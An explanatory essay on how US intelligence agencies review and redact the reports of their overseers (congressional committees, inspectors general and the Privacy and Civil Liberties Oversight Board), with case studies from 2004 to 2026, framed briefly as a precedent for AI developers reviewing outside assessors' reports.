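# Overseen agencies' control over what their overseers can publish, and the question for AI developers

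## What classification review is and who carries it out

In classification review, US officials read a draft report on secret government activity before its public release and mark the passages that must stay secret. The report's writers then cut or rewrite those passages, or dispute the markings. The reports come from congressional committees, from inspectors general (watchdogs inside government departments) and from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that examines counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. These overseers investigate intelligence agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), largely by reading records that the agencies hold and have marked secret. The reviewers work for the executive branch, and often for the agency under investigation, so an agency can have a say in what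 the public learns about its own conduct.

Companies that build advanced AI may end up with the same arrangement. A developer that opens its internal records to outside assessors has real secrets to protect, and will want to read the assessors' report before it is published. Intelligence agencies and their overseers have about fifty years of experience with this kind of review.

### What makes information classified

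Presidents, rather than Congress, have written nearly all of the classification rules. The current rules are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), updated in May, still uses the order's definitions of the levels of secrecy. National Security Council staff set out to overhaul the system in June 2022, but the effort had led to no new policy by the time the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees classification, published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

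Under the order, an official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, the power to decide that something is secret in the first place. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, of which the most relevant here covers intelligence activities, sources, methods and codes. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". Where there is significant doubt, the official should leave the information unclassified, though nobody can enforce that instruction in court.

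Two further rules matter to anyone writing an oversight report. A leaked secret stays classified even after a newspaper prints it, and an overseer who wants to mention it normally still needs the agency's agreement. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal a further connection that meets the test for secrecy, and investigative reports consist largely of such connections.

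### Who decides, and why the overseer usually cannot

Original classification authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and subordinates to whom they delegate it in writing. The group is small; the Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 delegations at 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024.

Everyone else who handles classified information does derivative classification. They quote, paraphrase or summarise information that is already classified and carry its markings over to the new document. Most classified documents are produced this way. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Lauren Harper, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites 58,501 original decisions in 2017 against 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. Those are the latest government-wide figures,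 because the Information Security Oversight Office stopped reporting them when the agencies' data proved too poor.

Overseers who write about a CIA programme are normally derivative classifiers. They work from documents that CIA officials have marked, and Obama's order requires derivative classifiers to "observe and respect original classification decisions". They cannot drop a marking because they think it wrong, even though they may end up knowing more about the programme than anyone at the agency. The official who made the original decision can declassify the information, as can that official's successor or supervisor and others to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) summarises the rule as allowing the agency that classified the information to declassify it. The Director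 of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies as a group, can also declassify it after consulting the agency, and so can the president.

Reviewers have some discretion when they copy markings, and without it the overseen party would gain little from doing the review. They work from classification guides, in which an agency lists what is secret and at which level, and these guides are often bad. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of them in fiscal year 2024 and found all but one deficient in some respect. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or were so lacking in authority that they left the decision to whoever was using the guide. The sample was small, covering only three departments and agencies, and included no guides from the CIA or the NSA. Still, two honest reviewers using a vague guide could mark the same paragraph differently.

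### The three kinds of overseer

**Congressional committees.** The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after temporary committees exposed abuses by the agencies. Agencies must by law keep both committees "fully and currently informed", which includes giving them information they request and reporting illegal activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). The committees answer to their chambers. Their staff generally need security clearances and must sign nondisclosure agreements. House members swear an oath of secrecy, but senators do not. Much of the committees' work stays secret, and they choose which investigations end in a public report. They also have their own powers to disclose secrets by vote, but have been reluctant to use them.

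Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and it reports to both the president and Congress. By law it may see executive agencies' classified records that bear on its work, and it must publish its reports as far as the protection of classified information allows. It cannot declassify what it finds, so it has tried to get facts declassified while it is still drafting its reports.

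An inspector general works inside the department he or she investigates and answers to both its head and Congress. The CIA had no independent inspector general until 1989, when Congress created the post after concluding from the Iran-Contra scandal that the agency was not inclined to oversee itself. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice. The inspector general reports to the intelligence committees twice a year and must keep them informed of "significant problems and deficiencies". Inspectors general have wide access to their own department's records. They generally publish what the law allows, but at an intelligence agency many reports reach only readers with security clearances.

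### From draft to public text

Obama's order contains no special procedure for oversight reports. Overseers and agencies work from habit, agreement and each overseer's own statute or rules, so the process varies. Usually, the authors first write a complete classified draft and mark each portion with its level of secrecy.

The draft then goes to the overseen agency for accuracy review. Agency staff look for wrong dates, misread documents and missing context, and send back comments. The overseer decides which to accept. Accuracy review is useful because investigators make mistakes, but it also shows the agency the findings well before the public sees them, which gives it time to prepare an answer.

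Classification review may run alongside or come afterwards. Officials go through the text and mark what must stay secret. If the draft draws on several agencies' material, each of them has a claim on its own, and one refusal is enough to hold a passage back. Harper notes that the State Department often approves a document for release only for the CIA to overrule it. (The cases she has in mind are mostly historical records, but the same rule of ownership applies to a new report.)

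The overseer and the agency then negotiate. The overseer can argue that a passage is not secret, or offer vaguer wording, such as a pseudonym instead of a name or a year instead of a full date. It can also take the dispute to more senior officials. The agency can agree to declassify something. The final document is either a redacted text, with gaps where words have been removed, or a public text without gaps and a classified annex for cleared readers. The order favours an annex, where practicable, when secrets make up only a small part of a document.

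The agency never formally acquires editorial control, the power to settle a report's findings and wording. It can only say which information is secret. That distinction may weaken over a long negotiation, because a finding reads very differently without its evidence.

The similarly named prepublication review covers former employees' memoirs and other manuscripts. People who take up secret work sign an agreement to submit later writings for clearance, and the agency enforces it against them as individuals. Committee staff sign nondisclosure agreements too, but a committee report is the work of an institution with a public duty to investigate, and its chamber's rules govern its release. The order also excludes the manuscripts from its procedures for challenging classification and requesting declassification.

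### Why the agency does the reading

The argument for letting the agency review the draft is strong. Suppose a report mentions that the CIA learned of a plot on a particular Tuesday. To the investigators this is an ordinary detail, but an officer who handled the case may know that only four people attended a meeting about the plot that day, and that one of them was the source. No outside reader, however careful or highly cleared, could tell that the date could identify the source, so any workable system has to show the draft to someone with that knowledge.

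But the same agency has an interest in how the report portrays it. The date may also show that it failed to act on a warning for three weeks. The officials who best understand the danger to the source work for the people whom the report criticises, and an outsider who sees only the deletion cannot tell whether it was made to protect the source or the agency. The decision also sometimes requires more than technical judgement. The order allows for exceptional cases in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for secrecy, and it leaves that judgement to the discretion of the agency's head or a senior agency official. When a report is about the agency, its own leadership therefore has to weigh the public's interest in reading criticism of it.

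Section 1.7 of Obama's order forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". President Reagan's order of April 1982 contained a ban in nearly the same words.

But the ban concerns purpose. It forbids an official to keep a passage secret in order to hide a blunder, but allows secrecy meant to protect a source, even if that also hides the blunder. Both motives are plausible for many passages in oversight reports, so proving a violation would require showing what the official was thinking.

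### Who enforces the ban

The main enforcer is the Information Security Oversight Office. If its director finds that an agency has classified something in violation of the order, the director can require the agency to declassify it. The agency may then appeal to the president through the National Security Advisor, and the information stays classified in the meantime. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information wrongly face penalties from a reprimand to dismissal, but their own agency imposes them. The office carried out five on-site inspections in fiscal year 2024. These looked at training, markings and guides across whole programmes, and would be unlikely to catch an unwarranted deletion in one report.

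Authorised holders of classified information, including people outside the agency that classified it, may also challenge a marking they believe is improper. An overseer's cleared staff appear to be able to use this route. Challengers go first to the agency and can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its six regular members represent the National Security Advisor, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives and the Departments of Justice, Defense and State. When a case involves CIA information, the CIA may add a voting member. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided one such challenge. It upheld the NSA's classification decision but told the agency to mark the information in finer detail.

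The panel is less deferential in its other main job, hearing appeals from people who have asked an agency to declassify specific documents. That year it ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part. Many of the documents were old (one set concerned Laos in 1961), so the result is weak evidence of how the panel would treat a report on a current programme. It suggests, though, that agencies keep withholding material well after they need to. The backlog is a larger problem. About 1,200 appeals were waiting, and the panel had decided or closed 58 in the year. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about twenty years.

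All of these routes end inside the executive branch, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. An overseer that suspects concealment therefore has to rely mostly on its own bargaining power.

### How review can shape a report

The most visible effect of classification review is that text gets cut. A reviewer can remove a name, a number or several pages, and the damage has little to do with how much is removed. Removing one date can break a chronology that the whole finding depends on.

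Review also causes delay. Obama's order sets no deadline for reading an overseer's draft, and few staff do this kind of work. Agencies across the government reported the equivalent of 19 full-time employees on declassification connected with Congress, against 539 on freedom of information requests. The delay can last longer than the public's interest in a subject, or the term of the committee that wrote the report. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, is an extreme case. It published its report in 2004, but seventeen interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings from its supporting records were still secret when the Public Interest Declassification Board issued its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The Board, an advisory body that can only recommend release, pointed out that keeping them secret went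 against the Commission's own stated wishes.

The last effect occurs before any reviewer sees the draft. Authors who expect a long fight over a paragraph may leave it out, or write it so vaguely that nobody will object. They may have good reasons, such as getting the rest of the report out before an election or a vote on the relevant law. Cuts usually leave black bars and delays can be worked out from the dates, but these omissions leave no mark, so outsiders generally learn of them only if someone who worked on the draft tells them.

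## Getting facts released before the report is written

An overseer can avoid some of that self-censorship by finding out what it may publish before it starts writing. It can ask the agency to declassify particular facts during the investigation and build the report on the answers, rather than send the agency a finished draft and argue over the cuts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has tried both approaches, with very different results.

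### The first Board's finished draft

Congress created the Board in 2004, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, but gave it no power to subpoena records and put it inside the Executive Office of the President, making it part of the institution it was supposed to oversee. In spring 2007 its five members unanimously approved the final draft of their first annual report to Congress. White House lawyers and aides then edited the draft.

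Working from a draft that The Washington Post had obtained, Solomon and Nakashima (2007), in *White House Edits to Privacy Board's Report Spur Resignation*, put the number of revisions at more than 200, most of them deletions. That figure includes corrections of grammar and minor facts. Chris Cannon, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that took up the affair, had a copy of the marked-up draft and said the vast majority of the changes were typographical or stylistic. But a few went much further:

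- White House staff deleted a passage on federal prosecutors' power to detain "material witnesses" in terrorism cases. They later restored it.
- They deleted the disclosure that the Director of National Intelligence's civil liberties officer had reviewed "potentially problematic" programmes. Weaker wording took its place in the final report.
- They deleted a reference to the Board's plan to investigate how the Department of Homeland Security gives travellers "risk" ratings.
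- They deleted the news that the Board had asked President Bush to order all agencies to cooperate with it.

Lanny Davis, a Democratic member, resigned on 14 May 2007. He explained why at a House Judiciary Committee hearing that July, published as *Privacy in the Hands of Government* (2008). The edited draft had come back two days before the report was due, and nobody had warned the members that the White House would edit it. Staff told them that the material-witness passage had to go because readers might connect it with the row at the time over the dismissal of several US attorneys. Davis called this "an essentially political reason" and said it had nothing to do with classified or sensitive information. The White House counsel, Fred Fielding, sided with Davis and restored most of the deleted text. Davis resigned anyway because he did not want to go back to Fielding for help every other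 week.

Other members were less troubled. Alan Raul, the vice chairman, told Solomon and Nakashima that the edits were "useful review and input". A Board official told reporters that the edits had not changed the report's conclusions, according to Roll Call's *White House Vets Privacy Report* (2007), and Davis had signed the final version. Davis did not accuse anyone of bad faith. In his view, the White House had treated the Board like any other White House office, which it legally was. Readers can judge the edits for themselves, because the committee printed the marked-up draft and the final report in the hearing record.

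The move to make the Board independent was already under way when Davis resigned. The House had voted for the change about six months before the hearing, and negotiators from both chambers were already settling the final text. The episode gave the bill's supporters a strong example. Raul opposed the bill, arguing that the Board would lose the easy access to officials that came with working in the White House. Congress passed the law that year, and the Board left the White House Office on 30 January 2008, according to the White House's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

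From then on, nobody at the White House could remove a passage just because it was badly timed, but the agencies could still withhold anything they considered secret.

### What the law requires the Board to publish

The 2007 law requires the Board to publish its reports "to the greatest extent" that secrecy and other laws allow. In practice the agencies decide how much it can publish, because the Board is only a derivative classifier.

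The law does not specify how hard the Board must try to get facts declassified. A Board that published only what the agencies had already declassified could reasonably claim to have obeyed the law, and so could one that spent months pressing them to declassify more. The Board has done both at different times, and this explains the difference between its reports at least as well as the agencies' strictness does.

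### The 2014 report on Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the NSA and other agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the programme in 2013. A bipartisan group of senators then asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to investigate it and one other NSA programme and to write an unclassified report, according to the report that resulted.

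The programme was still highly classified, so an unclassified report would have contained little unless the agencies released more information. According to Secrecy News' *When the Administration Asks Itself to Declassify*, the staff had already read the classified material and knew exactly which facts a public explanation would need. They took those facts, one by one, to the responsible agencies and asked for their release.

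The Board accepted that the facts it wanted released were secret under the existing rules and asked the agencies to reconsider each one, whereas an ordinary classification review takes the existing markings as settled. Staff called the method "lateral declassification" because one executive agency was asking another. Secrecy News suggests that this helped, because an agency finds it harder to ignore a request from inside the executive branch and is less likely to become defensive than when the request comes from Congress or the public.

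The agencies answered before the Board had finished its report. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the Board's executive director, said they granted more than 90% of the requests, and David Medine, its chairman, said this made over one hundred facts public. Staff had assumed that the report would need a classified annex, but they had enough public material to do without one, and the Board released the whole report in July 2014.

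The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later recalled that it had sharply disagreed with the Board's finding that the programme was sound "at its core". But EFF could read the Board's full reasoning and say where it thought the Board had gone wrong.

### Why the order matters

Suppose an investigation finds that an agency kept Americans' emails for two years longer than its own rules allowed. To say so publicly, the overseer must disclose both the limit in the rules and the age of the oldest emails. An official who reads the finished draft can see that these two facts together show the agency broke its rules. The official can keep the finding from being published by declaring either fact secret, and can probably find a respectable reason to do so.

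Now suppose the overseer asks about the limit six months earlier, in a list with thirty other facts. The official has to judge whether releasing the limit would harm national security, without knowing what the report will say about it. The official may still refuse, but refusing selectively is much harder.

A refusal also does less harm at that stage, because the overseer can look for another fact that supports the same point, or appeal to someone more senior, without holding up a finished report. The first Board got its edited draft back with two days to go, and an overseer in that position will accept cuts that it would have fought earlier. The agency also cannot bargain over facts it has already released when the final text comes up for review.

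This method has limits. Agency staff have sat through the interviews and supplied the documents, so they can infer a good deal about where the report is heading from a list of requests. They can still refuse a request, and the Board cannot overrule them. The finished report also needs its own classification review, because it may contain facts that were not in the requests, or combine released facts in a way that reveals something new.

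The 90% figure also needs some caution because it covers only the requests that the Board made. Sensible staff do not ask for things they are sure to be refused, so the agencies may never have had to rule on the hardest cases. The figure also counts every request equally, though one refusal can matter more to a report than fifty approvals.

The year 2014 was also an unusually good time to ask for facts to be released. Snowden's leaks had already put many related details in the newspapers, and the Director of National Intelligence had publicly endorsed releasing more about current surveillance. "A lot of political wind was at our back," said Peter Winn, the Board's acting general counsel. Secrecy News concludes that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the method from that of the timing. That seems right, although the leaks can't be the whole explanation. Snowden also exposed the NSA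 search system XKEYSCORE, but the Board's report on it stayed secret for three years.

### The CIA reviews

In July 2014, the month it published the Section 702 report, the Board announced a review of counterterrorism activities under Executive Order 12333. President Reagan issued this order on intelligence gathering in 1981, and it covers a great deal of surveillance abroad that Congress has left largely unregulated. The Board planned a public report on how the order works, along with three detailed studies, or "deep dives", of particular activities, two involving the CIA and one the NSA.

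PCLOB's first CIA study examined how the agency used financial data against the Islamic State. The Board adopted it unanimously on 3 January 2017, and the CIA released a redacted version on 10 February 2022, after two senators had asked for it. A footnote in the adopted text cites a CIA accuracy review of the Board's notes, so the agency was apparently correcting those notes well before there was a report.

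The second CIA study never became a Board report. Staff gave the agency two documents. The CIA released one, a short list of recommendations, with redactions, and decided that the other must stay fully classified. The released pages do not show what kind of data the study covered. One recommendation is that the CIA periodically check whether the use of something "provides continuing value", but the words identifying what is used are redacted.

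Even so, the public learned from the recommendations that a safeguard was weak, though not what it was protecting. When a CIA analyst searches this data for information about an American, a box pops up as a reminder that the search needs a foreign intelligence purpose. The analyst does not have to write that purpose down, so anyone who later audits the searches will struggle to tell which were justified.

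Before the senators asked, the Board had refused a Freedom of Information Act request for its studies from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Board consulted an intelligence agency, which it did not name, and replied in 2020 that its "deep dive report" was "neither segregable nor releasable" (Herchenroeder, 2020, *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order*). This meant that it could not release the report or separate out a part that was safe to release. Cato's Patrick Eddington objected that the Board was letting the body it audits decide what the Board could distribute.

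The report was probably the one on financial data, since neither of the other two studies had produced a finished Board report by then. If so, less than two years later the CIA released many pages of a document whose secret and releasable parts supposedly could not be separated. Some of the information may have become less sensitive in the meantime. A simpler explanation, given in the CIA's own release statement, is that the senators asked and the agency's director ordered a review to release as much as possible.

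A Board spokesperson told Eddington that the material belonged to the intelligence agencies, which decide what is classified, and that "neither the previous Board nor the current Board had any expectation" of an unclassified version. So the Board had written the study for cleared readers from the start, rather than seeking a public version and failing to get one. By the time outsiders asked for the study, the only options were to redact a secret document heavily or to withhold it.

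Mixing public and secret material in one document can also delay the public part. Around December 2016 the Board finished a Top Secret report on a directive from President Obama that limited how agencies handle personal data from surveillance, including foreigners' data. According to Gorski (2018), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, the government was still withholding the report in July 2018, even though significant portions were unclassified and a senator and the European Union had requested it. The Board eventually released a partly redacted version to the journalist Charlie Savage, who had requested it in spring 2017. In *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases PPD-28 surveillance report*, Savage said it largely confirmed his earlier account that many of the reforms had put existing practice into writing.

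### LeBlanc's statement on XKEYSCORE

The NSA study was about XKEYSCORE, a system that lets analysts search huge stores of intercepted internet communications. The work took six years, partly because the Board had too few members to act during some of that time. Members approved the report by voice vote in December 2020, and it went to Congress and officials in classified briefings in March 2021.

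The Board's long-promised public report on Executive Order 12333 came out in early 2021. The 26-page report described the order more than it analysed it, as EFF complained. According to The Markup, its three paragraphs on XKEYSCORE contained little beyond the fact that the Board had studied the system and delivered a classified report.

Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member, called the classified report poor in a statement dated 12 March 2021. The statement was also classified because it discussed classified matters. LeBlanc published a redacted ten-page version on 29 June, after a clearance process that took about fifteen weeks.

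LeBlanc aimed most of his criticism at the Board. He wrote that the report read "more like a book report" than independent analysis, that it did not address whether the system was effective, and that the previous majority had rushed it through before a member's term ended. He called the Board's failure to seek declassification "inexcusable". He also complained that the NSA, when asked in 2015 for its legal analysis of the system, had produced only a 13-page memo written the following year. The agency later told the Board that it had earlier analyses, but had not handed them over.

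Adam Klein, the Republican who chaired the Board when it approved the report, called it "highly factual, substantive and apolitical" and said the Board had asked hard questions about collection and compliance. An NSA spokesperson said the agency had carried out appropriate legal reviews. The New York Times' *Privacy Watchdog Board’s Secret Report on N.S.A. System Fell Short, Member Says* (2021) reported both sides and noted that outsiders could not easily judge between them while the report was secret. The vote was also disputed. Several officials said nobody had opposed the report at the meeting. LeBlanc said he had abstained, and the next day he asked to be recorded as voting against it.

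The heaviest redactions in LeBlanc's statement were to one of his most serious points. *The Republican PCLOB Cover-Up of NSA's XKEYSCORE Use*, a post on the national security law blog emptywheel, quotes the passage at length. LeBlanc wrote that the Board had learned in November 2020 of compliance reports about XKEYSCORE from the previous year. Some involved "questionable intelligence activities", the official term for conduct that there is reason to believe broke the law or an official policy. The clearance process removed the number of reports, the number that involved questionable activities, and one whole sentence, but kept LeBlanc's charge that the Board had not asked for the details.

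Anonymous officials then told The Washington Post that there had been hundreds of incidents in 2019 and that a majority counted as questionable. Another told The New York Times that they were relatively minor, such as a typing error that brought up the wrong person's information. They may well have been minor, but the official could say so anonymously in a newspaper, while LeBlanc, who had put his name to his criticism, could not publish how many there were.

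The report became public only in early 2024. Savage (2024), in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*, found nothing newsworthy in it that had not already come out in the argument over LeBlanc's statement. A library catalogue entry for PCLOB's *Report on certain NSA uses of XKeyscore for counterterrorism purposes* (2020) lists about 99 pages, the marking "Derived from: multiple sources" and a declassification date of 31 December 2046.

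The public learned more from LeBlanc's ten-page dissent than from the whole report, and nearly three years sooner. One likely reason is that the dissent consisted largely of judgements. Saying that nobody checked whether a system works reveals nothing about how it works. A long technical description does reveal that, and in 2014 the Board got one published only because it had asked for the facts to be released before it wrote its report.

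### The 2023 and 2026 reports

In 2023, the Board returned to Section 702 and published a comprehensive unclassified report with classified annexes. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, the Board's list of its publications, says the report updated the 2014 account and added material where "greater transparency is now possible". The annexes were a step back from 2014, when the Board needed none, but the main text was still written for the public.

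The third report, in April 2026, is arranged differently. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the White House, the relevant agencies and Congress received a classified version "with significant additional information". Readers of the public version generally can't tell which paragraphs are complete and which have been shortened, whereas a separate classified annex would show them roughly where the secret material is.

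The report's executive summary states that agencies averted a number of threats to human life and critical infrastructure partly by searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. This claim is among the main arguments for allowing such searches without a warrant. The summary gives no details of these cases, and a public reader cannot know whether the classified version makes the claim more or less convincing.

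More recently the Board's staff finished a classified report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. The public has only a summary.

### Control through appointments

Early declassification also does not affect who sits on the Board. In 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Board needs three members to conduct oversight business, so it issued the 2026 report as the work of its staff, under a policy for periods without a quorum.

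Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* dismissed the report on those grounds. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it "a product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said it was "not a real PCLOB report". A Board spokesperson replied that the Board "continues to produce professional staff reports" under rules a full Board adopted in October 2024. In December 2024, a Board with a quorum had also approved the start of the project.

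The critics mostly object to the Board's current membership, which does not by itself prove the findings wrong. But some of the report's emphasis does favour the agencies. Its executive summary says that FBI searches for Americans' information fell by about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and warns that too few searches could leave threats undetected. It also reports that searches on sensitive subjects, such as political and religious organisations, rose from 227 to 839. But it omits the 2024 total of 5,518, which shows that searches rose by about a third in the latest year. Classification does not explain the omission, because the intelligence agencies published the 2024 and 2025 totals themselves on the same day as the Board's report.

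## Negotiating cuts to a congressional report

The Senate Intelligence Committee has generally finished a classified report first and then argued with the agencies about how much of it the public may read. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worked in the opposite order in 2014. The committee gives up the advantages of asking early, but it has more to bargain with than the Board had.

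### How the two sides bargain

The CIA marked up the committee's 2004 report on Iraq. In 2020 the committee sent its last volume on Russian election interference to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A committee can also ask the White House to lead the review, but the CIA may still be involved because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Countering CIA's Conflict of Interest in Declassification*, the White House is unlikely to know the underlying records well enough to conduct the review alone.

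The reviewers send the report back with their proposed cuts marked, and committee staff negotiate with them. The staff have a big advantage over a journalist who requests secret records. They wrote the report, so they know what each cut would hide and can recognise a frivolous one at once. They can then take the dispute to the White House.

The committee can also complain in public, write legislation the agencies dislike, or use the Senate's power over appointments. At a hearing on 5 May 2020, its chairman announced that the last Russia volume was ready for review. The witness, John Ratcliffe, who needed the Senate's approval to become Director of National Intelligence, committed to a quick review. The committee submitted the volume ten days later, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Submits Fifth and Final Volume in Russia Investigation* (2020).

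A blunter threat is to publish nothing until the agencies give way. This is an odd threat to make, because an agency that dislikes a report may be quite happy for it to stay in a safe. It works only if the public is waiting for the report and will blame the executive for the delay. (The Senate also has a slow procedure for publishing without the executive's consent.)

The agencies' main advantage is that they can usually delay at little loss to themselves, while elections and adjournments limit how long a committee can wait. According to a Washington Post editorial quoted in Relyea's *Secrecy Versus Openness* (2004), Congress's joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks wrangled for more than six months to get approval to publish, and still had to black out a whole section, the "28 pages". The agencies can also warn that a passage will get someone killed or lose the country an ally's help.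 A senator can rarely disprove such a warning, and would be blamed for ignoring it if the harm occurred.

### The 2004 report on Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, after its intelligence agencies had reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. No stockpiles of these weapons were found. The committee spent a year examining how the agencies had got it wrong and wrote a 511-page report. At a press conference transcribed by Fox News, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said that most of the key judgements in the agencies' main prewar assessment were overstated or unsupported by the raw reporting.

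The CIA had already asked for its cuts when the committee unanimously approved the report on 17 June 2004. In a statement that day, Roberts and the senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, said the committee was "extremely disappointed by the CIA's excessive redactions" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004). A CIA official told Time that the review was meant to protect sources, methods and other secrets, and "not to stifle criticism".

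The report came out on 9 July. News accounts quoting Senate sources had said the CIA wanted to cut half of the text. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, put the final cuts at 16% of the words. If both figures are right, the CIA dropped about two-thirds of the cuts it had wanted. The Archive described a month of back-and-forth, while Senator Ron Wyden (2004), in *Statement on the Intelligence Declassification Provision in the Intelligence Reform Bill*, recalled more than six weeks of arm-wrestling.

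Members of both parties were unhappy with the process. Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, called it "old fashioned horse-trading". Trent Lott, a Republican on the committee, accepted that the CIA had to protect sources and methods, but said most of its first cuts were "everyday, unclassified words", according to the Congressional Record's *Report of Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004). He thought the agency was "too close to the intelligence process" to judge such reports objectively. Roberts and Lott were Republicans dealing with a Republican administration four months before a presidential election, so party politics doesn't explain their complaints well.

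Wyden later credited Roberts and Rockefeller with the reduction. According to the Congressional Record's *National Intelligence Reform Act of 2004* (2004), he said that well over half of the report, including the most important sections, would have stayed secret if they had not held firm. Roberts said that the CIA's acting director, John McLaughlin, had helped the committee "press back on the redaction efforts".

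The CIA may have initially marked a lot of harmless text as secret, or it may have agreed to release some real secrets to end an embarrassing dispute. Neither fits a system that is supposed to classify information based on the harm its disclosure would do. Within a week of the report's publication, two senators from each party introduced a bill to create an independent board to review disputed classifications (Congressional Record, 2004).

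The remaining cuts damaged some parts of the report much more than others. On pages 49 and 50, the committee discussed a British government paper about Iraq's weapons, but the only sentence left in said that the British had published the paper.

The committee itself caused some of the redactions. According to the Archive, it withheld several sections from the CIA until publication day so that the agency could not release its own version first. These sections gave the evidence for some of the harshest conclusions, including that the CIA had misled Secretary of State Colin Powell before his speech to the United Nations. The CIA did not publish first, but on publication day readers got those conclusions without the supporting discussion.

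Even so, the committee got the CIA to release more than an ordinary requester could. On 1 June the agency had answered the Archive's Freedom of Information Act request for the main prewar assessment by sending 93 pages. Only 14 of them had any text, and nearly all of it was already public. The Senate report, released five weeks later, contained more of the assessment.

### The 2006 follow-up reports

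On 8 September 2006 the committee published two more reports. One compared prewar claims about Iraq with what investigators found after the invasion, and the other dealt with information from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Rockefeller said the review had improved substantially since 2004. But the committee still protested in print that the decision to classify parts of its findings and conclusions was "without justification", according to the Congressional Record (2006). Wyden worried that some of the cuts were meant "to shield individuals from accountability", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Intelligence Reports Are Overclassified, Senators Say*.

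The biggest argument was over pages 96 to 98 of the report on prewar claims, which concerned a CIA document about an alleged meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The published text said that no such meeting had occurred. Two days later, Vice President Dick Cheney answered "We don't know" when a television interviewer raised this with him.

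Rockefeller said the hidden pages showed "warning bells" going off about the Prague story shortly before a speech President Bush planned for 14 March 2003, days before the invasion. He thought the White House wanted to keep the pages secret because they were embarrassing. Kit Bond, a Republican member, replied that there was no evidence the document had ever reached top policymakers. The cut therefore hid evidence about what officials knew when they were making the case for war, but not whether the meeting took place.

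Roberts took the agencies' side. He told the Senate that the document was a cable between an undercover CIA station abroad and headquarters, and that officers could not write such cables quickly and frankly if they expected to see them in print. Foreign services that work with the CIA also expect it to keep their words confidential. Rockefeller answered that the committee's two reports already cited operational cables about thirty times, and read out a passage from one of them about an informant codenamed Curveball. Roberts replied that the problem was the information in this particular cable. The CIA's director had explained why in a letter that was also classified.

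Rockefeller's examples show that the CIA releases the contents of some operational cables, so the type of document could not justify the cut by itself. Neither his examples nor the committee's protest shows that this cable was safe to release. Roberts had supported the protest because he thought some other passages should be public, but he considered these three pages properly classified.

Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, tried to release the pages through an amendment to a port security bill, but Roberts blocked it. Members of both parties agreed to ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to review the parts of the reports that were still secret.

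In 2004 the chairman and the senior Democrat pressed the CIA together, and it conceded a lot. In 2006 the chairman agreed with the CIA about the pages the Democrats most wanted released, and those pages stayed redacted. Two cases are not much evidence, but an agency is probably under less pressure to concede when only one party on the committee is pushing.

### The Russia volumes

The Senate Intelligence Committee published five volumes on Russian interference in the 2016 election during 2019 and 2020. With the fifth, on counterintelligence, it tried to start negotiations from its own text rather than the agencies' cuts. Along with the classified report, it submitted a proposal for a properly redacted public version, nearly 1,000 pages long, to which the agencies could then object. The committee says it adopted the classified version and then worked with the agencies to settle the public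 one.

The public version came out in August, about three months after submission. The committee may have saved some time by proposing its own redactions, but doing so also showed the agencies which passages the committee was willing to cut.

Many important details stayed secret. The committee said publicly that Paul Manafort, the chairman of Donald Trump's campaign, had been willing to share information with people close to Russian intelligence, and that this was part of "a grave counterintelligence threat". But Wyden complained in a letter to the Director of National Intelligence that the account of Manafort's dealings with one of those people, Konstantin Kilimnik, was extensively redacted.

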